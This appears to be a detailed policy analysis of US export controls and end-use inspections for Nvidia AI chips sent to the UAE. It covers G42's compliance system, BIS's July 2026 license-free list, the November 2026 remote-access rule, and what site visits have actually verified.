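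A civil penalty can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Mondaq advisory. The government usually does not have to prove intent in a civil case. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, but prosecutors generally seek them only for deliberate and serious violations. BIS can also deny a company export privileges or put it on the Entity List.

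Business Recorder put the value of 35,000 Blackwell chips at roughly $1 billion, or about $28,600 each. At that price, twice the value of the goods exceeds $370,000 once seven chips are involved, so for AI chips the value soon becomes the more important figure. If BIS treated the whole purchase as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $2 billion. BIS would probably seek much less for a late report. It is uncertain how BIS would value a refused visit, because a refusal does not involve a particular number of missing chips.

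BIS also has to collect the penalty, which is easier with G42 than with a small trader in Dubai because G42 has property within reach of American courts. It operates an AI supercomputer in Buffalo, New York, according to Alvarez & Marsal. G42's largest potential loss is still its supply of future chips.

None of this binds the UAE. If a license required G42 to admit BIS officers within seven days of a request, G42 could agree to a visit and an Emirati ministry could still postpone it for three months. G42 could then argue that it had kept its promise. BIS could hold up the next license or start the procedure it adopted in 2022 for governments that block checks, but its officers would not have seen the chips.

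The two governments did not publicly resolve this when the working group met in March 2026. According to the State Department, the United States promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", a phrase also quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Emirati officials wanted closer alignment with US standards while preserving the UAE's "sovereign decision-making". They may not have been thinking of inspections, but a government could invoke the same principle to approve or refuse each visit.

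### G42's compliance system

G42 keeps American chips in a system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). In a November 2025 press release (Medianet, 2025), the company said that the RTE would govern its newly licensed chips and had been "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines. That wording is vaguer than a statement that BIS had inspected and certified the system.

In a later announcement, G42 describes the RTE as a secure computing framework it developed in coordination with the US and Emirati governments. The RTE restricts physical entry and computer logins, screens staff, logs and monitors activity continuously, and separates regulated equipment from other systems. The controls follow the principles of SP 800-53, a catalog of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

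These measures are sensible, and the logs would be valuable to an inspector. But such standards mainly help an honest owner keep out intruders and disloyal staff. BIS also has to consider whether the owner might admit a prohibited customer, in which case the owner would control the locks, the user accounts and the logs.

In the same announcement, G42 proposed a system that could help. It intends to build a "common operating picture" that would continuously verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It also intends to track computing use cryptographically, down to individual "tokens". G42 doesn't define "tokens", which could mean either the pieces of text that a language model processes or digital credentials.

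If US officials received this information directly, they could learn whether a rack had moved without visiting. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who co-chaired the working group, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. But G42 promised regulators only "structured engagement channels". It did not say that they would have a live feed or be able to test the data against the machines.

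It is also unclear how much of the system exists. The State Department's account of the March 2026 meeting calls the RTE "already operational" but says that G42 and its American partners "are exploring" the common operating picture. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*, however, describes the common operating picture in the present tense, saying it gives US partners continuous and verifiable visibility. (Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that the UAE joined in January 2026.) The embassy may have been describing later progress or presenting a plan as a finished system.

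#### Who audits it

G42 does not name an auditor in its announcement. It promises "auditability", which means that someone could audit the system, not that anyone has. Alvarez & Marsal staff helped design and implement the RTE while at another firm, so if they audited it, they would partly be checking their own work. Alvarez & Marsal's disclosure of interests lists a Commerce-approved oversight role at KAUST but none at G42.

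The same paper calls the RTE "US government-validated" but gives no date, scope or result for the validation. It also reports that BIS has referred to G42's framework as a model for future license conditions. Officials may well have examined the RTE closely before approving 35,000 chips, but that would be a review of the design before delivery, not an audit of its operation afterward.

An independent audit would need to compare G42's records with evidence that G42 does not control, such as the suppliers' lists of serial numbers and the source of customers' payments.

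### The dispute over unpublished conditions

Critics objected from the start that outsiders could not judge the security promises. In May 2025, Axios noted that the announcements left it unclear whether there would be limits on who could use the chips and for what. The Cipher Brief reported that some experts and Democratic lawmakers doubted the assurances. Others worried about the companies involved. Alison Szalwinski of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, asked in The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* whether closer business ties between China and the Gulf might create more opportunities to sell chips to China illegally.

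Hawkins reported that people familiar with the November approvals declined to give details of the security conditions. The public therefore knew the maximum number of chips the approvals allowed, but not whether a US official could count them.

The administration replied that the protections were strong. James Hewitt, a National Security Council spokesman, told Axios that the administration was committed to keeping the most advanced technology out of adversaries' hands. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, told The Hill that the agreement contained "historic commitments" to align Emirati regulations with American ones and prevent diversion. The Commerce Department said in November that its requirements were rigorous and that BIS would monitor compliance.

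There are good reasons to keep some conditions secret. A published security plan could help an intruder, a customer list could reveal commercial secrets, and US export law generally keeps licensing information confidential. These reasons are weaker for the basic terms. BIS published the reporting schedule and the rules for reviewing records when it created the Data Center VEU, and it could have done the same here without revealing security details such as where G42 puts its cameras.

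The administration's replies show that it had asked for protections, but outsiders cannot tell from the replies whether a license lets officers open servers at short notice or requires only a report twice a year.

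## License-free chips for approved UAE recipients in 2026 and the inspection rights that remain

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the UAE government, two Emirati AI companies and eight American ones to receive AI chips in the UAE without a license. The rule does not require any of them to accept visits, commission audits or report how many chips they hold. It probably also ended the conditions on chips that some of them had already received under license. BIS can still ask to visit. In November 2026, it added a control on data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries, but that control depends on knowing who the customers are, which an officer can rarely learn by visiting a data center.

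### From a global draft to a rule for one country

The Trump administration withdrew its draft worldwide chip rule in March 2026, so any site visits that the draft would have required at large data centers never became law. In July, BIS changed the rules for the UAE alone. It removed the country from groups D:3 and D:4, which it uses to restrict trade that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons or missiles, and added it to group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*). *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE was the first Arab country to gain that status.

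This alone would have freed every buyer in the UAE from the chip license requirement, because BIS was not enforcing the requirement for A:5 countries. BIS therefore kept it for the UAE and exempted only the recipients named in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740.

| Recipient | AI chips without a license | License Exception STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
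| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, absent further notice |
| Core42, G42's cloud-computing business | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, absent further notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, is not on the list of approved recipients either. BIS said it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, but it could still attach conditions to those licenses.

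Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. For License Exception STA, BIS said it would consider an applicant's compliance record, but it set no separate test for chips. Unlike the Data Center VEU, the July rule does not require security plans or a customer list, and it gives the departments of Defense and Energy no formal role. BIS could visit an applicant before the decision, but 30 days is a short time to arrange a visit and assess a large data center.

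### What it means to "become U.S. companies"

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. BIS says in the rule's preamble that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status, but it does not define the phrase.

G42 could register a parent company in Delaware, move its headquarters to the United States, or sell control to American owners. BIS described the eight American companies on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", so perhaps the most natural reading is that G42 must move its headquarters. But BIS did not use that term for what G42 and Core42 must become, so it may have meant something else.

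The choice would affect how much BIS could learn without traveling. BIS could subpoena a Delaware parent, but the computer logs and the managers who approve customers might stay in Abu Dhabi. If the headquarters moved as well, an American court could reach more of the people and records. Neither change would affect an officer's access to the data centers, which would stay in the UAE.

The approval ends automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note that sets this date does not mention becoming an American company, so BIS could extend the approval even if neither company had changed its nationality. If both had become American, they would still need BIS to act before the deadline.

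Before renewing the approval, BIS could ask G42 for regular inventories and a right to inspect its data centers. If the approval lapses, the two companies will need licenses for new chips, but the rule adds no new duties for chips they received while approved.

### What the rule leaves out

The July rule sets no schedule of visits for license-free chips and requires no audits or inventory reports. It also doesn't identify the data centers, and the address column for G42 and Core42 reads "[RESERVED]". The Data Center VEU would have given an officer a list of authorized buildings to visit, but Supplement No. 8 lists companies, and a company such as Microsoft can have several sites in the UAE.

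BIS also loses the information that comes with a license application, such as how many chips a buyer wants and what it plans to do with them. Exporters normally declare shipments from the United States in the government's Automated Export System, which BIS can search, but servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi do not appear there. To estimate how many chips G42 has received, BIS might have to ask Nvidia and the server manufacturers.

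BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year, across all types of goods. At 29.7 minutes per application, it put the saving at 25 hours and $950 a year. This estimate covers only the time spent on forms. It excludes what companies save through shorter waits and fewer conditions, and what BIS loses when it can no longer impose those conditions.

#### Chips that arrived under license

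G42 and Microsoft already had licenses for the UAE when the rule took effect. Whether the security and reporting requirements in those licenses still apply depends mainly on section 750.7(i) of the EAR.

Under that paragraph, license conditions stop binding the exporter and the foreign recipient once the goods qualify for a license exception or no longer need a license. It covers conditions that would not apply to a shipment made without a license. The goods remain subject to the general export rules, and BIS can still punish earlier violations. Paragraph (h) of the Data Center VEU rule worked much the same way.

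Suppose G42 had received 20,000 licensed chips by July 9, 2026, under a license that required it to report every six months and admit BIS officers. From July 10, a supplier could have sent G42 the same chips without a license. Under the plain terms of section 750.7(i), G42 would no longer have had to file the reports or allow the visits, even for the 20,000 chips it already had. It still could not have resold the chips to a Chinese military institute, because the general rules forbid such a sale without a license.

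Some duties might have survived if G42 accepted them in a separate agreement with the US government, or if the UAE promised them in the unpublished part of the 2025 deal. BIS could also argue that particular chips do not qualify for the exemption, which applies only if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list. If G42 had been holding chips for an unlisted company, the license conditions on those chips would probably still apply.

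G42 may also keep its security system running because it wants BIS to renew its approval. That incentive is strong, but inspectors can rely on it less than on a legal duty, because G42 could maintain excellent locks and logs and still decline to show them to an officer.

#### Military goods come with a promise to admit officials

License Exception STA, by comparison, requires the supplier to obtain a written statement from the recipient before shipping (EAR section 740.20(d)). Every recipient must promise to give the US government records of the transaction on request. For military goods in the "600 series", a recipient that is not the government of an A:5 country must also agree to permit a US end-use check.

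A private company in the UAE that receives a controlled part for a military aircraft under STA therefore has to consent in writing to a check. G42 can receive tens of thousands of AI chips without signing any such consent. The STA statement does not apply to those chips because G42 is not eligible for STA and the July rule lets it receive them outside any license exception.

The American companies on the list can use the STA license exception, which BIS said would help them import thermal imaging cameras and other security equipment for their data centers. They must promise to provide records on those cameras, but not on the chips in the data centers.

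A company's promise under STA to allow a check covers only the goods in the shipment, not everything on the site, and it doesn't bind the Emirati government. But it establishes that the company has agreed to a check, which is more than BIS asked for with AI chips. BIS could have adapted the same statement for chips with little effort.

### What BIS can still use

Several of BIS's ordinary powers survived the July rule:

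- BIS warned that a place on the list does not override Part 744 of the EAR, which requires licenses for certain dangerous uses and users. A listed company would still need a license to pass chips to a firm on the Entity List, for example.
- Companies must still keep records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. Invoices and serial numbers from the supplier can show what an operator ought to have.
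- BIS still has an export control officer in the UAE, and said in the rule that it works closely with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion.
- The officer can still ask to make a post-shipment verification, even for goods that needed no license.
- BIS can remove a company from the list. The rule sets out no grounds or procedure for removal, but BIS added the companies without prior public comment and could presumably remove them in the same way.

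None of this gives an officer a new right to enter a building, but a listed company may agree to a visit because it wants to stay on the list.

If BIS could not complete a check, it could also put G42 on its Unverified List, where G42 would have to promise its suppliers in writing to cooperate with checks. G42 would then have a clearer written duty to accept checks than it has as an approved recipient.

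BIS would probably hesitate to list G42, a company at the center of an agreement between two presidents, since it has often failed to list much smaller companies. The possibility of being listed still gives G42 a reason not to ignore an officer's request.

Visits seem least likely at government sites. The UAE's armed forces can now receive AI chips without a license, and their approval has no expiry date. If a US officer asked to count chips at a defense ministry data center, the government that had to permit the visit would also own the chips. Few governments would welcome a foreign law-enforcement agent there, even if they had good relations with Washington.

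### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that wants American AI chips in the UAE can try to buy them or rent computing power from someone who has them. BIS has required a license for sales to such companies since November 2023. In May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they receive the chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

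The export rules mostly did not cover renting out chips. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Abu Dhabi could therefore have received chips lawfully and then rented them to a company that could not have bought them.

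The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that removed the Data Center VEU. BIS described the new control as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that lawyers took the unusual credit as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

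#### Twelve million units of computing power

Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China in that group, along with neighbors of the Gulf such as Iran, Iraq and Lebanon.

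TPP, or total processing performance, is broadly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in question, and the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758.

The limit allows access to at most 758 H100s. WilmerHale calls this threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export small orders of more than twice that much computing power without a license.

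The threshold is very small compared with the Gulf's planned data centers. If a newer chip had four times the TPP of an H100, access to 190 such chips would exceed the threshold. That is about 0.5% of the 35,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 in 2025.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that an older control, in section 744.23, has always covered shipments made on behalf of a restricted company, including when that company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. The two controls can lead to different results. The table applies them to China-headquartered customers that rent H100s.

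| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | New control: more than 12 million | Older control: more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer rents 600 of a data center's 1,000 chips | 9.5 million | Below | Above, at 60% |
| One customer rents 1,000 of 100,000 chips | 15.8 million | Above | Below, at 1% |
| One customer rents 400 chips at each of two large linked sites | 12.7 million | Above | Below |
| Two unrelated customers each rent 500 of 100,000 chips | 7.9 million each, 15.8 million together | Unclear | Below, at 1% together |

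The third case matters to cloud companies with data centers in several countries. BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one. An officer in Abu Dhabi might see records for only 400 of the chips, with the other 400 in another country. The fourth case is unclear because BIS did not say plainly whether operators must add together separate restricted customers' use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

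The control also applies after delivery. If an operator starts giving a restricted company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an "in-country transfer", although the chips have not moved. The operator then needs a license even if it had no part in the original sale. A data center that was already serving such customers must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that filing an application by that date is not enough.

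BIS made an exception for systems used only to rank or recommend products and content, such as the ones online shops use. The supplier must report such an arrangement to BIS. A data center could claim that a Chinese retailer uses its chips only for recommendations, but the same chips can train a language model.

#### Who must know the customers

Holland & Knight reports that suppliers must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, so a data center that keeps its customers secret risks losing its supply of chips.

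The data center may need to ask its customers about their own clients, because the control can cover work done for those clients. For example, a software company in Dubai might rent chips in Abu Dhabi to train a model for a company in Shanghai.

When no license is needed, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The recipient must also follow BIS's guidance on checking customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). As written, these duties also cover license-free deliveries to G42.

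The main benefit for BIS is that American suppliers should now have useful records about Emirati data centers. BIS can subpoena these records in the United States without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi. But the records will mostly describe what the operator told the supplier, so they will not prove who really owns a customer.

The Super Micro case has raised doubts about relying on suppliers. Even without fraud, a salesperson may accept a vague answer from a customer that wants thousands of servers. BIS could reduce this risk by comparing the supplier's file with the operator's records and network logs, preferably on site.

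#### What it changed for the UAE list

The recipients on the July list kept their exemption. Holland & Knight describes the November rule as requiring a license for chips for the UAE, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The firm calls the requirement new, but BIS had been enforcing one there since 2023.

BIS probably had a technical reason to restate it. In July, the requirement for the most powerful chips came from a worldwide rule that BIS was enforcing only in certain places. The November rule repealed the worldwide requirement. The UAE was by then in A:5 and no longer in D:4, so the chip controls would not have covered it without a separate provision.

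The remote-access control also applies to the listed companies. It is in Part 744, and BIS had said in July that the list does not override that part. WilmerHale notes that the control has no exception for data centers run by American companies. Microsoft can therefore receive 10,000 chips in Abu Dhabi without a license, but it needs one before giving a Chinese company access to 1,000 H100s there.

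BIS reviews applications for such licenses case by case and could make inspections a condition. The November rule thus gives BIS a way to regain some of what it gave up in July. But an operator that says it has no such customers, or keeps them just below the threshold, would not have a license, so BIS could not impose that condition on it.

BIS can also notify individual companies that they need a license for specified items because of the risk of a prohibited use. After a credible tip about a data center in Abu Dhabi, it could use this power to stop further deliveries until the operator answered its questions. But it would need to suspect something first, and without regular reports it has fewer chances to notice a problem.

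Host governments also have more to lose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. The threat of a lower status could matter to the UAE, which had joined Country Group A:5 only four months earlier. BIS did not say whether refusing end-use checks would count as tolerating evasion.

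The control may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale concludes that BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear. The doubt is strongest where BIS regulates a foreign company's service rather than a shipment of chips, and an Emirati operator would have most reason to contest that part of the rule.

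### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

The July rule changed nothing for Saudi Arabia, which remains under the license requirement for countries in D:4. Humain must therefore keep applying for chips, and BIS can attach conditions each time. The rule probably ended the conditions on G42's authorization, but it did not end those on Humain's November 2025 authorization or on the licensed section of the Shaheen III supercomputer.

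Under the November rule, BIS presumes that it will approve most chip applications for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026), so a company in Riyadh can expect approval. The presumption does not extend to the UAE. Listed Emirati companies face no review, but an unlisted one may face a harder review than a Saudi company would.

Two neighboring data centers on the Gulf could thus have the same chips and the same customers but very different duties. BIS can write an inspection clause into the Saudi operator's next license, but if the Emirati operator is on the list, an officer has to rely on goodwill to inspect its site. The difference comes from the status Washington gave each country and has little to do with how well either company protects its chips.

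### Was the July rule a good trade?

BIS defended the rule mainly as a reward for a close ally. It cited the UAE's help against Iran, its 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These are reasons to want good relations, but they don't show that chips in the UAE are safe from diversion or misuse.

BIS also called the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, which is more relevant. It gave no figures to support this, such as the number of shipments Emirati officials had stopped or end-use checks they had helped arrange. News coverage focused on access. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that the rule opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and oil and gas technology without a license.

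The rule is easiest to defend for American companies. When Microsoft sends servers to its own data center in Abu Dhabi, BIS already has authority over the company at home, and Microsoft would risk far more than the value of the servers by diverting them. Requiring a separate license for each purchase adds delay and may reveal little that BIS could not learn from Microsoft's headquarters. Because BIS has so few officials overseas, it can reasonably spend more of its time on obscure traders.

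That argument is weaker for G42 and Core42, at least until they become American companies in some meaningful sense. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said the decision would strengthen AI security and disputed "inaccurate" commentary about it. He may be right that a company with a valuable status will protect it carefully. But Core42 benefits directly from the decision, so his assurance does not replace an independent check.

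The main objection is that BIS could have dropped the licenses without dropping the reports. It did something similar in November for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for recipients with American headquarters or parent companies need no license there, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report includes the parties, destination, product, TPP and quantity. BIS would therefore receive a monthly count of chips shipped to Microsoft in Malaysia but not of those shipped to Microsoft in the UAE.

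Dubai has long been a transit port, so if BIS argued that diversion is more likely in those five countries, the claim would be hard to accept without evidence. A monthly report is also little work for a large company. The reports would give an officer in the UAE a total to compare with the machines on site, though they would not show how anyone was using the chips.

The rule also gave away US bargaining power. Before July 10, the UAE wanted a status that only Washington could grant, and the United States could have asked for a standing right to inspect in return. It may have obtained one in private, but the published rule contains none. BIS's next opportunities to require an inventory report are the renewal for G42 and Core42 in April 2027 and the comment period on the November rule, which Morrison Foerster says runs until January 19, 2027. A right to enter Emirati data centers would also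 require the UAE's agreement.

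## What visits have verified at UAE facilities

The public evidence about American AI chips in the UAE consists mostly of assurances. The Commerce Department announced strict conditions for G42's chips in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vouched for the country's export controls in July 2026. Neither statement mentions a US official visiting a data center and finding the right chips there. G42 and Microsoft describe their own security, and newspapers cite unnamed officials, mostly about G42's past dealings with China. Officials may have inspected some of these sites, but outsiders cannot confirm what they saw.

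The most useful evidence would be a published result naming the site, the date and what officials found. An official assertion is weaker because it gives a conclusion without the findings behind it. A company's statement about itself is weaker still because the company wants more chips. A press report based on unnamed sources can reveal what officials and companies would rather hide, but readers cannot question the sources.

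### What US officials have said

BIS's published figures for end-use checks don't show whether anyone visited an AI data center in the UAE. Some of the checks probably took place there, because the officer in Dubai covers only two other countries. But that officer also has to monitor a large trading port, and visits to trading companies alone could take up a whole year.

In its July Federal Register rule, BIS says it works with Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods and to keep "illicit procurement networks" from exploiting the UAE's new status. This official assertion concerns networks that buy goods and send them elsewhere, and does not address who logs in to a server that stays in Abu Dhabi.

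The State Department came closer to describing a particular facility. According to Bloomberg Government, after the two governments' working group met in March 2026, the department acknowledged G42's progress in building an "already operational" Regulated Technology Environment, the system in which G42 keeps American chips. Someone in the US government had evidently formed a view of the system, but the quoted words don't show whether that person had visited a data center, read G42's documents or watched a presentation.

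Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February that G42 had agreed to build a common operating picture that could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using its clusters improperly (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). He called it a pilot for a possible model, "on a voluntary basis". His testimony is evidence that G42 had agreed to build the system, but not that US officials had checked G42's customers. A voluntary system also gives those officials no right to keep receiving its data.

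Helberg also told the committee that the UAE had "worked to address" American concerns about transactions involving China. This suggests that US officials had learned of specific deals and raised them with the UAE government. He gave no examples in the remarks that Combs quotes, so it is unclear whether any of the deals involved chips or whether an end-use check had uncovered them.

#### A check that the government did disclose

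The Commerce and Justice departments can choose to disclose a check. On November 17, 2026, they published a joint statement about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company they were investigating over suspected chip diversion. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, sought sales records from Nvidia in May 2025, and carried out an on-site check with Singaporean authorities the next month. During the check, agents interviewed Megaspeed executive Alice Huang.

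Getting the supplier's records before the visit makes sense, because agents then know what equipment to ask about when they arrive. The host government also took part, and the Emirati authorities could do the same.

The departments disclosed the check 17 months after it took place, while critics were accusing Commerce of acting too slowly. Two days before the disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. The disclosure was unusually open, giving the month of the visit and the name of a person agents had interviewed, but it was incomplete as a published result, since MeriTalk reports no finding about how many chips were there.

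### What the companies say

In November 2026, G42 told EnterpriseAM, "We will continue to operate in full compliance with all applicable requirements" (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). BIS did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

The word "applicable" limits what the statement covers, because the July rule does not require G42 to file inventories or admit inspectors. The company could comply fully with the published rules without ever showing a US official its server halls. The statement was more informative while G42's license conditions were in force, although outsiders could not read those conditions.

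G42 also pointed to its American shareholders, partners and subsidiaries. EnterpriseAM mentions a September Bloomberg report that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest to a US company, and also raises the possibility of putting G42's most sensitive parts under American control with a separate board. Either change could give American directors access to customer records and inventories. But directors answer to the company's owners, and BIS would not learn from either arrangement what had happened to chips before the directors arrived.

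Microsoft reported that it already had chips equivalent to 21,500 A100s in the UAE. In September 2025, it received approval to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The total of 81,900 is the amount authorized and does not establish how many were running.

Microsoft has good reason to know where its own servers are, so its figure is probably reliable as a company's account of its holdings, but it isn't the result of an inspection. To compare that account with the machines, an official would first need the number of chips of each model, the address of each site and the serial numbers.

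### How much there was to inspect

A visit can check only equipment that has arrived, but official announcements mostly describe equipment that companies are allowed to buy. The first reported approval for G42 came well before the 2025 agreement. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (September 2024) cited one person with knowledge of the matter who said that Washington had approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 earlier that year. The report does not establish that the chips were delivered.

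More than a year later, Commerce approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42. Only a "first batch" had reached the company by the time BIS dropped the license requirement in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which gives no number. If that batch had 5,000 chips, for example, an officer who found all of them in place would have checked the whole delivery but only a seventh of the number approved.

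The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, called Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt project involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to UAE Preferred's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). Al Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (May 2025) gave a target of 200 megawatts for 2026. That would be 20 percent of the first phase and 4 percent of the planned 5-gigawatt campus.

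In July 2026, Just Security wrote that satellite imagery suggested the campus was moving forward despite the war with Iran, but it did not say how many megawatts were in operation. Satellite images can show new buildings and perhaps cooling equipment, but they can't show whether the racks inside contain chips. The ambassador's 200 megawatts should therefore not be taken as capacity in operation.

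The target was ambitious. In a model by two of the article's authors, connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months on average before the war. A project of that size that began when the two presidents announced the campus in May 2025 would have come online around March 2027, or September 2027 if the war adds six months to construction, as the article assumes. Work on the campus may have started earlier or gone faster than average, so this is only a rough test of the schedule.

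Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, so a 200-megawatt site could hold about 70,000. An officer would need a very different plan for a full site of that size than for one that had received only its first shipment.

### The war with Iran

Just Security reported in July 2026 that Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war, and that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. The fighting had also disrupted Gulf ports, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened in a video to attack the Stargate campus. Iranian missiles struck Amazon data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

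Just Security does not report whether US officials canceled or postponed any visits, so the disruption to the data centers does not show that end-use checks were disrupted too. Some effect would be reasonable to expect, because an embassy might restrict travel or an operator might turn visitors away from a damaged building.

The US-UAE AI working group met in Washington on March 26, about three weeks after Amazon's servers went offline, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). BIS wrote in July that it maintained an export control officer in the UAE. Neither fact shows that the officer could enter a data center during the fighting.

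The war also makes an inspection harder once the officer is inside. Suppose an operator had 1,000 controlled servers and says that a strike destroyed 50 of them. If it lost 40 and sold the other ten, the officer would still count 950 machines, as the operator's account implies. The officer would need to examine the wreckage or find serial numbers in repair and disposal records. An insurer's assessment of the loss could also help, because the insurer doesn't want to pay for servers that survived.

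Offline servers are also harder to check than working ones. Staff cannot demonstrate them under load, and recent electricity bills would show low use whether the machines were damaged, switched off or gone. Records from before March therefore matter more for any site that lost power or equipment. These difficulties do not suggest that Amazon diverted anything.

### What the evidence supports

The table lists and grades the best evidence for each thing a visit might verify at a UAE data center. None of this evidence is a published result from a visit.

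| What a visit might verify | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arrived | Microsoft reported chips already in the country; Just Security wrote that a "first batch" had reached G42 | Company statement for Microsoft; press report for G42 |
| Quantity | Microsoft gave a total in A100 equivalents; for G42, the US Commerce Department published only a ceiling | Company statement for Microsoft; official assertion of the ceiling for G42 |
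| Location | G42 plans to verify chip locations electronically, according to Circuit | Company statement about a plan |
| Physical security | The State Department called G42's secure environment operational, according to Bloomberg Government | Official assertion |
| Customers | Helberg said G42 had agreed to build a system that would verify users, according to Combs | Official assertion about a plan |
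| Workloads | G42 plans cryptographic tracking of computing use, according to Circuit | Company statement about a plan |
| No onward transfer | BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it monitors sensitive trade with Emirati authorities | Official assertion |

The evidence is strongest for the arrival of chips, which is also one of the easiest things for an officer to confirm. The evidence on customers and workloads consists of descriptions of systems that G42 intended to build. The State Department's remark about physical security is more useful than those plans because it describes something that existed. But an environment can be operational without being secure, for example if too many people have access to it.

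The row on onward transfer deserves particular caution. Finding every listed chip in place would be good evidence that nobody had moved those chips by the day of the visit. Monitoring trade through a port provides weaker evidence because smugglers try to keep their shipments out of the official records. BIS may have stronger, unreleased evidence from individual sites.

### Why results stay secret

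The main legal reason that findings from these visits are not public is the confidentiality clause of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h). The clause would normally cover both a report on a visit to a licensed data center and the license conditions the officer went to check.

Inspection reports, like license conditions, can contain legitimate secrets. If BIS found something suspicious, publishing it could also warn the company before investigators had finished. But the same confidentiality rule covers favorable results, so the public may learn nothing even when BIS finds no problems.

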